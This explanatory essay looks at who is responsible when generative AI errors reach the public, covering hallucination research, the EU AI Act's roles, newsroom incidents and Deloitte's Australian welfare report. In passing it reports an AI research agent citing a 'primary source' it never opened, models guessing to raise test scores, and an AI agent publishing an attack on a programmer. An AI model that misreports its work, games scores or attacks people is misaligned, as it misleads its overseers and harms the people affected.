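# What institutions' public failures with generative AI show about deployer responsibility

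## Who is a deployer, and who else stands between an AI model and the public?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. Since 2023 newspapers, governments, consultancies, companies and political campaigns have published material made with it, and some of that material was false, misleading or unwelcome to the people who saw it. People have disagreed about whether the developer, the deployer or a supplier should answer for such material. The developer is the company that built the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that used the model in its own work and presented the output to others under its own name. Suppliers are the firms and freelancers in between.

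The deployer is usually held responsible for a generative AI system's mistakes. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on why the software made the mistake and who could have noticed it. In an invented example, a town council's housing officer asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet about damp in rented homes, and the draft cites a medical study that does not exist. The officer pastes the text into the council's template, and the council sends the leaflet to four thousand households.

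### How a language model invents a source

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large formula for predicting text. The developer fits the formula to an enormous body of writing until, for any run of words, it gives a usable probability for each word that might come next. To produce a leaflet, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step a few hundred times. It doesn't look anything up in this process, and a plausibly worded false sentence can get as high a probability as a true one.

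Hallucination is false output presented as fact. Errors in the training text cause some of it, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that well-calibrated models (roughly, models whose probabilities match real frequencies) will produce some falsehoods even after training on error-free text. Their argument treats a text generator as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold and as an error otherwise. On an even mix of valid statements and errors, the classifier will get some fraction wrong. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice that fraction, minus two correction terms that are small when calibration is good and wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

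The sorter fails on facts that have no pattern behind them. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these come up constantly in the training text.

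That floor applies to a model after its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce false answers, and Kalai and colleagues (three of the four worked at OpenAI) blame test scoring for the false answers that remain. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that a DeepSeek model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three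 different wrong dates.

Citations are close to the worst case for such a system. Their format is extremely regular (surname, year, title, journal), so the model reproduces it almost perfectly, but the fact that a particular person wrote a particular paper may appear in the training text once or never. Quotations have the same weakness, because the exact words a health minister used on one afternoon can't be derived from the way the minister tends to talk.

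*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models supply references. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the newest of which dates from May, the figure was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists usually had a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. This fits the statistical account fairly well, since most citations in running text print only the first name and "et al." The test may overstate everyday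 rates of fabrication, because 50 of the 69 passages had a fabricated reference when published and may have had no obvious real paper to find.

One model in that test, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all its responses. Nearly all the others almost never declined. Researchers disagree about whether abstention can solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model that abstains avoids giving a false answer without giving the right one.

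Models already have some internal mechanisms for declining to answer. *Do I Know This Entity* found internal signals that track whether a model recognises a name, and showed that manipulating them could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines by default unless something else in the network suppresses that response. Developers therefore have at least some control over how often their models invent answers.

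Web search helps but does not solve the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems with search, now fairly old, and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The "deep research" products, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse as a group than ordinary chatbots with search (10.7% against 4.8%). When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1%. But a working link does not show that a person or an AI read the page. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research agent that labelled a Volkswagen web page its "primary source", although the log shows that the agent never opened that address.

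### What each party can see and control

Suppose the council bought its chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trained the model) | Training data and test results, but not the leaflet | How the model behaves by default, including how readily it declines |
| Cloud host (runs the model on its computers) | The traffic passing through, which customers expect it to keep private | Whether the model runs on its machines at all |
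| Supplier (the vendor) | Its own settings and its customers' usage data | Standing instructions, search functions, filters, warnings |
| Deployer (the council) | The purpose, the audience and the finished leaflet | Whether to use AI, who checks the draft, whether to publish |
| Employee (the officer) | The request and the draft | What to ask for, and whether to look up the study |
| Reader (a tenant) | The printed page | Whether to believe it |

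One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out. A developer may instead release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others can run it on their own machines. The developer then can't see how people use the model or restrict particular features after release, as it could if it hosted the model itself. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a cloud host may be able to withdraw a model entirely but cannot restrict particular features.

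The gaps in the "see" column matter because developers and vendors can each give a model standing instructions, known as system prompts, that change how it answers. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain sees only its own prompts, so the council would have no way of knowing that its vendor had told the model always to include a supporting reference. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts that a firm can see little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues named the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds reasons why firms fail to warn one another: firms keep what they know confidential, some do not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when two firms' products interact.

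So the developer may know how often its model invents references without knowing that a council is about to print one. The council has probably never seen an error rate, but it knows what it is printing, and the officer could have caught the false study in a minute with a search engine. That ability to check is the strongest practical reason for holding the deployer primarily responsible, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* accepts it for professionals whom a regulator already supervises. It would keep the professional user primarily responsible, but have regulators also weigh what each other party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

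### "Provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, and the two most relevant here are provider and deployer. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that amendments in July 2026 changed neither definition.

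The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, interpret "authority" as assuming responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. This does not require technical control, so the council is a deployer even if none of its staff understand the technology. The housing officer, acting under the council's instructions, is not a separate deployer, and the council would remain the deployer if a freelancer operated the chatbot on its behalf and under its control.

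An organisation is both provider and deployer when it builds a system, or has one built, puts it into service under its own name and then uses it. The Act's phrase "putting into service" covers an organisation's own use, so it need not sell the system to others. If the council commissioned its own "Housing Helper" chatbot and used it to draft leaflets, the council would have both sets of duties. It could also become a provider by modifying a bought system, for instance with new training data, and putting the result into service under its own name. Subscribing to someone else's chatbot would not alone make it a provider.

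The legal meaning of "deployer" is narrower than the everyday one. If a design agency wrote the leaflet with AI, and the council made no decision about whether or how the agency used it, the council is not a deployer on the Commission's reading, even though its crest is on the cover and most tenants would hold it responsible. A platform or broadcaster that only passes on someone else's AI-made content is not a deployer either.

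### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for such a leaflet often mean different things by the word. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six senses of responsibility to trace where disputes about it come from, and three of those senses are enough here.

Someone may be responsible in the sense of having caused the harm. Nearly everyone in the chain did, because the false citation would not have reached anyone's home without the model, the vendor's settings, the officer's request or the council's printing budget. Causation alone is therefore very little help in deciding how to divide responsibility among them.

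Whether someone had a duty to prevent the harm is a separate question. The answer depends on their role, and on what a person or organisation in that role could reasonably have known and done. The council has a duty to check what it tells tenants about their health. It is much more debatable whether the vendor had a duty to warn the council, or whether the developer had a duty to make the model decline more often.

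Liability, the legal obligation to pay, correct or stop, does not always coincide with either. If no tenant acts on the leaflet, the council has still failed in its duty but may owe nobody money. Conversely, many legal systems make employers pay for damage their staff do at work even when the managers did nothing wrong.

Negligence combines the three. In *What does it say about me*, Greenberg describes it as causing harm by taking less care than you should have, and gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking whether the patient is allergic to it. Much public argument about AI skips a step in that reasoning. People who say "The chatbot made it up" identify a cause, but the duty to check remains. Those who say "They published it, so they must pay" go from a cause to a remedy without showing that the law provides one.

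### Mistakes and deliberate uses

The leaflet was a mistake, because the council did not want a false citation. The argument is about care, which depends on whether the error was foreseeable, who could have caught it and how easily, and who had said what about the tool's reliability. The developer is part of that argument because its product failed at something the user wanted.

In a deliberate use, the organisation gets the output it asked for. If the council had requested a picture of a contented tenant who does not exist and printed it beside an invented endorsement, the software would have worked as intended and a check for errors would have found none. The dispute would be over whether the council should have done this, whether readers would think the tenant was real, and whether the council should have told them otherwise. The developer's share of responsibility would depend on whether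 its model should have refused the request. Some cases are mixed, such as when a council wants the picture but does not consider whether it will mislead anyone.

EU legislators wrote this distinction into law in 2026, when they banned AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such images. A provider can break it unintentionally, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

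## How did AI errors get into the news, and what did editors change?

Newspapers employ people to check copy before publication, but AI errors have got past them. How the errors got through depended mostly on where the copy came from. Some outlets ran their own AI tools. Others bought copy from a supplier, printed something a reporter had got from a chatbot, or accepted an article from a contributor who turned out not to exist. Apple's AI summaries also put false headlines under publishers' names, but the publishers had no part in that. Most of the incidents below appear in Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list on the website of Press Gazette, a British trade publication.

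### Tools that the outlet ran itself

The US technology site CNET began producing short personal finance explainers in November 2022 with in-house AI software rather than ChatGPT. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that editors generated an outline for each story, then expanded and edited the AI draft before publishing it. CNET published 77 of these articles, about 1% of its output in that period. After a complaint about factual errors in one of them, it audited all 77 and corrected 41.

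Guglielmo said that only a "small number" needed "substantial correction" and that several others had minor faults, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. In one correction quoted by CNN, the article had told readers that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% a year would earn them $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. The wrong figure is the balance at the end of the year, so an editor reading for sense could easily miss the error. CNET's editors also had no reporter to ask where a figure had come from. They would have had to redo every sum, which would have used up much of the time the tool saved. In some articles CNET also had to replace phrases that were "not entirely original", according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

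CNET paused the tool, changed the byline on the articles and made the AI disclosure easier to see. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) describes the site's later rules. People would still test products by hand, but CNET would explore using AI to analyse data, draft outlines and write explanatory content, the kind of content that had gone wrong the first time.

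In 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-written fact box that nobody had checked. Many newsroom codes now forbid this. *AI Best Practices* (2025), the code of the French international broadcaster France Médias Monde, uses the formula "Human > Machine > Human", meaning that a person decides to use AI and a person validates the output. That rule would have stopped Politiken's fact box but probably not CNET's explainers, since editors had worked on all of the explainers.

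In October 2025, Chris Quinn, the editor of the Ohio local news site Cleveland.com, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" who would have a chatbot turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-check them, as CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes. This arrangement is better than CNET's in one respect, because the facts come from a reporter and the specialist can check the article against the reporter's material.

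### Copy from a supplier

In November 2023 the technology site Futurism found that *Sports Illustrated* had run product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated headshots. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, said a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that humans wrote them all, some under pen names to protect their privacy. Two of Futurism's sources said AI had written some of the text. Arena Group removed the reviews and ended the partnership. Even if AdVon's account was true, *Sports Illustrated* had presented invented people to its readers as real reviewers, and Arena Group's defence was largely that it had trusted AdVon's assurances.

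Clickout Media, a search-marketing agency, bought the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider, and in early 2026 it replaced human staff with AI "writers" that had fake photographs and biographies. The sites then filled up with AI-written stories about casinos. No editor's check would have prevented this, because the publisher did it deliberately.

The best-documented supplier case was a mistake in May 2025, when the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* both published a summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books. Several parties handled the list before it reached readers.

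Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, used an AI agent to create a list of books and did not confirm that the books existed. He could have checked in a few minutes using a library catalogue or an online bookshop. An AI-generated list of titles and authors carries the same risk of invented entries as a list of citations.

Buscaglia was freelancing for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator that sells ready-made features to newspapers. King Features said it had "a strict policy" against creating content with AI and that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. Such a policy relies on freelancers to disclose their own AI use unless someone also checks the copy. In the explanation Tobitt quotes, King Features does not mention anyone looking up the titles.

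King Features then sold the list to what it called a handful of publishers, as part of a supplement called "Heat Index". The *Sun-Times* said it ran the supplement "without review from our editorial team". The paper also did not indicate that the section came from a third party, so readers had good reason to think that someone at the paper had read the books.

So Buscaglia was the only person who could have been expected to check the list, and everyone after him relied on the person before. He publicly took the blame, calling it "a really bad error on my part", and regretted that the others were "taking the shrapnel for it". King Features ended its relationship with him. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its electronic edition and now requires licensed content to meet the paper's editorial standards and state clearly where it came from. The *Inquirer*'s editor, Gabriel Escobar, said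 the use of AI violated the paper's internal policies and that the paper was looking at ways to improve its vetting of supplements.

The *Sun-Times*'s change matters more than the dismissal because it puts the duty on the organisation whose name is on the page. But newspapers buy supplements partly to save their own staff the work, and paying staff to check every line uses up some of that saving. A standard for bought-in copy will achieve little unless the paper also gives someone time to apply it.

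This case also fits the legal categories poorly. Leaving aside that the supplement appeared in the United States, neither newspaper would have been a deployer under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, because neither had decided anything about Buscaglia's use of AI. They still received nearly all the public criticism a deployer would expect, and it is hard to call that unfair, since they could have stopped the list.

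### A reporter's own use of a chatbot

In February 2026 Ars Technica, a US technology site, published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had said that an AI agent wrote and published an attack on him after he rejected its proposed code. The article linked to Shambaugh's blog but quoted sentences that did not appear there. Readers noticed, and Ars Technica withdrew the article.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and the article's co-author, published a detailed account of how this happened, which Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces. Edwards was working from bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from a new post of Shambaugh's to the previous day's draft. To collect exact quotations for the outline, Edwards tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused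 to process the post, apparently because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words from that exchange ended up in the notes as a quotation. Edwards did not check the notes against the blog before writing. The other co-author, Kyle Orland, had trusted Edwards to supply accurate quotations and had no role in the error.

Luke Plunkett, who wrote the Aftermath article, was unsympathetic. He pointed out that the blog post was only a couple of pages of plain English, and that copying a quotation is among the most basic things a journalist does. Copying and pasting would have been quicker and safer than using a chatbot, whose version of someone's words may not match the original.

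Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and said that the site's written policy already prohibited it. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said that under the policy, Ars Technica does not publish AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and presented as a demonstration. But Edwards, the reporter, did not set out to publish any. By Edwards's account, the article's text was human-written and the tool was used only to list references. The error came in during note-taking, before the writing that the policy dealt with.

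Ars Technica later closed that gap by banning the use of AI to extract statements that it attributes to a source. Even a tired reporter can't easily misread the new rule. Enforcing it is more difficult, because an editor can't tell from a draft whether a quotation came from the source or from an AI tool. The editor can, however, open the linked blog post and search for the sentence, which catches invented quotations whether a chatbot or a person made them up.

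The *New York Times* made a very similar mistake a few months later. Tobitt reports that it attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views in words he had never used. The paper issued a correction, which Press Gazette lists among the cases of May 2026. A summary is fine in a reporter's notes, but it becomes a fabrication when someone puts quotation marks around it. A chatbot's summary may read enough like speech to be mistaken for a quotation.

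AI tools can also insert another publication's material into an article. In January 2026 the *Times* ran a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* by a freelancer, Alex Preston. A reader later wrote in to say that parts of it resembled the *Guardian*'s review of the same book. Preston admitted using an AI tool on a draft and failing to spot the *Guardian* material it had inserted. The *Times* added a note to the review and stopped working with Preston. In this case, as in Edwards's, readers found the problem and the writer accepted full responsibility. That is to both writers' credit, but it was also convenient for their publishers, because blaming one person leaves little reason to ask why nobody else checked the copy.

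### Contributors who did not exist

Editors have the clearest excuse when someone deliberately deceived them. In May 2025 *Wired*, the US technology magazine, published a story by a freelancer using the byline Margaux Blanchard. It took the story down soon afterwards, when Blanchard made an unusual request about payment. Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch*, then received a suspicious pitch from the same person and alerted Press Gazette. Its reporters checked Blanchard's published work and found that most of the stories relied on named people they could not trace online. Business Insider, SFGate and *Cone Magazine* also removed articles.

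*Wired* acknowledged that the story had not received a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, and said that first-time contributors should generally get both. Following that procedure might well have exposed Blanchard's deception.

Blanchard's two first-person essays led to a wider search at Business Insider. By September 2025 the site had removed a total of 38 essays because of doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true, and the *Washington Post* reported that it had also removed 19 author pages. First-person essays are easy to fake because only the writer can vouch for what happened. Business Insider said it found no such problem in its news articles. Its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff that it had "bolstered our verification protocols", but gave little detail about the new checks.

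In April 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit, published an AI-written column about the gig economy under a fictitious author's name. The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, noticed nothing odd about the column, but the invoice raised suspicion because it was in a different name. The author's social media links were dead or non-existent, the portrait was AI-generated, and an editor elsewhere had already realized that the same author was fake. At this paper, as at *Wired*, the payment process exposed a deception that editing had missed. A simple precaution would be to run the checks needed for payment before publication. The paper pulled three more planned columns and began work on an AI policy and staff training.

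Identity checks would not stop everyone. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of *The Local* in Toronto, accepted a pitch about private medicine from a freelancer named Victoria Goldiee, then began to wonder whether Goldiee was in Toronto. Hune-Brown eventually spoke to Goldiee by telephone, so there was a person behind the byline. But people quoted in Goldiee's earlier articles denied ever having spoken to her. Four publications, including the *Guardian* and the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland*, removed articles. The Scottish journal's editor concluded that the quotations were probably fabricated, apologised to the people named and began a review of its editorial process. The editors would have learned far more by calling one of the quoted sources than by scanning a passport.

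*The Grind*, a small Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue in June 2025 after one writer admitted inventing the people and places in an article and the editors came to suspect that AI had written seven others they had commissioned. When the editors asked the writers for sources, some sent false telephone numbers. The magazine now vets new writers, checks facts early and runs drafts through detection software.

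Even the research journal *Science* published work by an impostor in 2026. Sources can also deceive publications. In April 2025 Press Gazette found that UK and US publications had widely quoted experts who were dubious or did not exist. Companies selling products such as vapes and CBD oil were apparently using AI to answer journalists' requests for comment, hoping for links that would raise their search rankings. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories. Reach, the largest commercial publisher in the UK, promised tighter controls and more training.

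This makes life harder for honest beginners. Kevin Edwards called it "unfortunate" to have to treat new writers with suspicion. For an editor with little time, the easiest way to avoid fake contributors is to commission only people they already know.

### The dispute over AI-written columns

In August 2026, two of the world's main financial newspapers took opposite positions on columnists who write with AI. Neither dispute was about a false statement, and the contributors were real, eminent people who apparently meant what they had submitted.

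The *Financial Times* published a column by Ricardo Hausmann, an economics professor at Harvard, criticising President Trump's tariffs, and readers complained in the comments that it sounded like a chatbot. Three days after publication, the paper added a note at the top but left the column up. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article* reprints the note, in which the paper explained that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it and that its editorial code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process".

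The code is a little less absolute than the note. The January 2024 version of the *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) says that, by default, nobody may use generative AI to write article text for publication. Its definition of generative AI includes software that summarises or transforms existing information, so condensing a draft would count. But staff and freelance contributors may ask for an exception. An internal panel must approve it, taking into account the safeguards for accuracy and whether readers will get suitable disclosure, and the writer must record it in a register. Under those rules, Hausmann's offence was partly procedural, because the paper did not know about the AI use and so could not weigh the safeguards or tell its readers.

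The *Wall Street Journal* faced a similar case about a week later, over an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller on the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. When the news site NOTUS asked whether a chatbot had written it, Druckenmiller said yes, "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". The *Journal* added no note and said that he had broken none of its policies (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, *Washington Post*).

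Paul Gigot, who runs the *Journal*'s editorial page, then explained the reasoning in a column that Roush (2026) quotes at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. Gigot's own staff may not let AI draft anything, because readers should know that they are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose to the amalgamation of a machine". He held outside contributors to a different standard because they aren't professional writers and readers want their expertise and experience. Many politicians and chief executives already use speechwriters or hire firms to write for them, and Gigot asked how different that was from using AI to streamline an essay. On this view, the important thing is the argument that the author makes and stands behind.

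The comparison with ghostwriting is partly persuasive. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, pointed out that underlings had long written op-eds for prominent people without much controversy. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* found it hard to justify banning ordinary contributors from polishing their prose with AI when papers accept columns written by a politician's press office, but she still would not accept an AI-generated argument or draft. Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, argues that ghostwriting shows how sloppy newspapers' op-ed standards already were.

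The defence is weaker on what a paper can know about how a piece was written. A speechwriter has normally talked to the client, and an editor can ring the speechwriter to ask where a figure came from. A chatbot may supply a reason the contributor had never thought of, and the contributor may leave it in simply because they like it. Gigot's test is whether the argument is the author's own, and an editor can't establish that from the text. Gigot relied on having known Druckenmiller for years, which is reasonable evidence about Druckenmiller. But an unknown contributor couldn't pass the test that way, and it wouldn't have helped *Wired*.

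Gigot's reasoning also barely addresses disclosure. A paper could accept AI-written columns and still label them. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Nover that the *Journal* should at least have labelled them, because audiences want to know whether a human wrote what they are reading. The investor Jason Calacanis called the lack of a label "unforgivable". The *Journal*'s newsroom, which is separate from the opinion pages, follows a different policy, under which a journalist must review any work that includes AI material. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that some newsroom staff and their union were worried about the precedent. European law is closer to Gigot's position than to Mahadevan's, since the AI Act exempts AI-written text from its labelling duty if a person has reviewed it and somebody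 holds editorial responsibility.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a journalism research site at Harvard, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would follow the *Journal*'s lead, and none of those who replied would, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The site that ran this summary discloses at the end that it drafts such articles with AI and has editors revise them. Rules still vary a good deal among these papers and Crikey, an Australian news site that had its own dispute in March.

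| Publication | What outside contributors may do with AI |
|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* opinion pages | Draft with it, if the argument is their own |
| *Los Angeles Times* | Research and reporting, but no generated text |
| *USA Today* | Basic spelling and grammar checks |
| *Financial Times* (2024 code) | No writing, unless an internal panel approves it first |
| Crikey | Nothing |

Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political adviser, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve her phrasing. Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that the site had never sent Tarnawsky its guidelines. *The Saturday Paper*, whose publisher also bans AI in its journalism, found that Tarnawsky had made limited use of ChatGPT on one of its articles and only added a note. In June 2026, the German daily *Tagesspiegel* removed a column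 by its former editor-in-chief, and another German daily, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, removed an op-ed by the premier of the state of Thuringia, according to MediaPost's *Two Top German Newspapers Publish AI-Written Articles* (2026).

One contributor who used AI to tidy some sentences lost four articles, while another who had AI write a whole op-ed was defended in a column. It is hard to find a principle that explains both outcomes. A paper can choose how strict its rule is, but it can hardly blame contributors for breaking a rule it hasn't shown them.

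Strict rules are also hard to enforce. The *Denver Post* screens submissions with a commercial AI detector, but its opinion editor is certain the paper has still published AI-written work. Jung has tried detectors and does not find them especially reliable. The problem extends well beyond a few famous names, since *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found AI text 6.4 times as often in opinion pieces as in news articles at three leading papers.

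### Politico and its union

In all of these disputes, management wrote the rules and decided what to do when someone broke them. Politico's journalists in the United States, however, had AI rules in their union contract. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first agreement in 2024. The agreement requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight.

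Politico's union filed grievances in August 2024 and took disputes over two AI products to arbitration. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate high on Politico's home page. Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' bylined work. According to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement from the parent union, NewsGuild, no editor worked on either product's output before readers saw it.

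Management argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report-Builder because it was "outside the newsroom", according to Roush (2025), *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, which draws on a Nieman Lab report on the transcript. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that product and engineering teams had built the tool and that editorial staff did not review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its error-filled reports as articles, Schatz said no, because the information and its organisation did "not reflect reality".

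That argument would have made the lack of review a reason not to require review. If it had worked, a publisher could have avoided applying its own standards by giving a tool to a different department, even though subscribers would still have seen the same name at the top of the page.

In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its agreement with the union over two AI products. Politico had not given the union notice or a chance to bargain, and had run the tools without human oversight. It left factual errors in the AI summaries uncorrected, and the AI reports had "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. The arbitrator accepted that AI is much faster than people, but found that, as Politico had used it, it could not yet match them for accuracy and accountability. Most of the public detail about the ruling comes from the union. *Politico journalists fight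 back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief did not dispute it, and told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the agreement.

The ruling is narrower than the union's word "landmark" suggests, because the arbitrator was interpreting one contract. Other publishers owe their staff these duties only if they have agreed to something similar. Politico owes the duties to its journalists, not its audience, so a subscriber who had relied on a false report got no remedy from the case. No union would have had standing to bring the case if Politico's contract had not mentioned AI.

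But the journalists obtained an outside decision that management had to act on, which readers' complaints had not achieved in any of the other cases here. The two sides spent months negotiating what should follow. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *VICTORY* announced.

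## How did invented sources get into government documents, and what did governments change?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, readers found invented or faulty sources in official documents in Australia, Canada, the United States, the European Union and South Africa. In the same period, an English police force admitted relying on information about a football match that never took place. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte wrote two of the documents, and public bodies prepared most of the others themselves. Consultancy work is easier to trace than a newspaper article because a contract records who agreed to what. In the Australian case, the government also released letters in which Deloitte and its client disagreed about what had happened.

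### Deloitte's two uses of AI in Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the framework worked as intended. Deloitte's work included comparing the system's code with the law and policy it was supposed to apply.

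The employment department had hired Deloitte from a panel of approved consultants run by the Department of Finance. Deloitte (2025) explained its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. It had proposed using AI to analyse the code and had set out the tools, the risks and the precautions. The employment department assessed the proposal and consented to a set of tools based on ChatGPT, which ran under the department's licence and in its account on Microsoft's cloud. The arrangement was fairly careful, and the known errors were in citations and a case summary, not in the analysis of code.

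Shortly before delivering its work, Deloitte's team used AI again, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". This time it used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, which ran on two older OpenAI models. The team asked the software to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case that a welfare recipient, Deanna Amato, had brought against the government. The team also gave it the source list and draft citations to "complete and format" in the required style.

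Formatting a citation means moving the year or italicizing the title, but completing one can mean supplying a missing title or page number, which language models are particularly bad at recalling. Deloitte said the team had entered "the complete source list", but did not explain how nonexistent books ended up in the report. Either the list already contained them, or the software replaced real entries that it only had to reformat.

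The court case carried a similar risk because the software was condensing a summary. Without the judgment itself, it could quote the judge accurately only if the summary contained the words. The published report included a made-up quotation from the judgment, according to the news story reposted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

### Who found the errors

Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the report came out in July 2025. Accounting Times credits Rudge with finding more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues. Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* reported the story in August.

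The employment department learned of the problem from a journalist's questions about four sources. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, forwarded the questions to Deloitte under the heading *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025). Two of the sources were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. One of the invented books appeared on five pages of the report. A third source, a journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams, did not seem to exist either.

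The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under a false title. The journal, year and issue were correct, which resembles the pattern that Topaz and colleagues found in their test of invented references. Deloitte cited the article to support a recommendation about modular software design, but Carney was arguing against imposing excessive conditions on welfare recipients. Bad formatting can't explain that mismatch. A person or some software had attached the article to a claim it didn't support, and nobody had checked the claim against the article.

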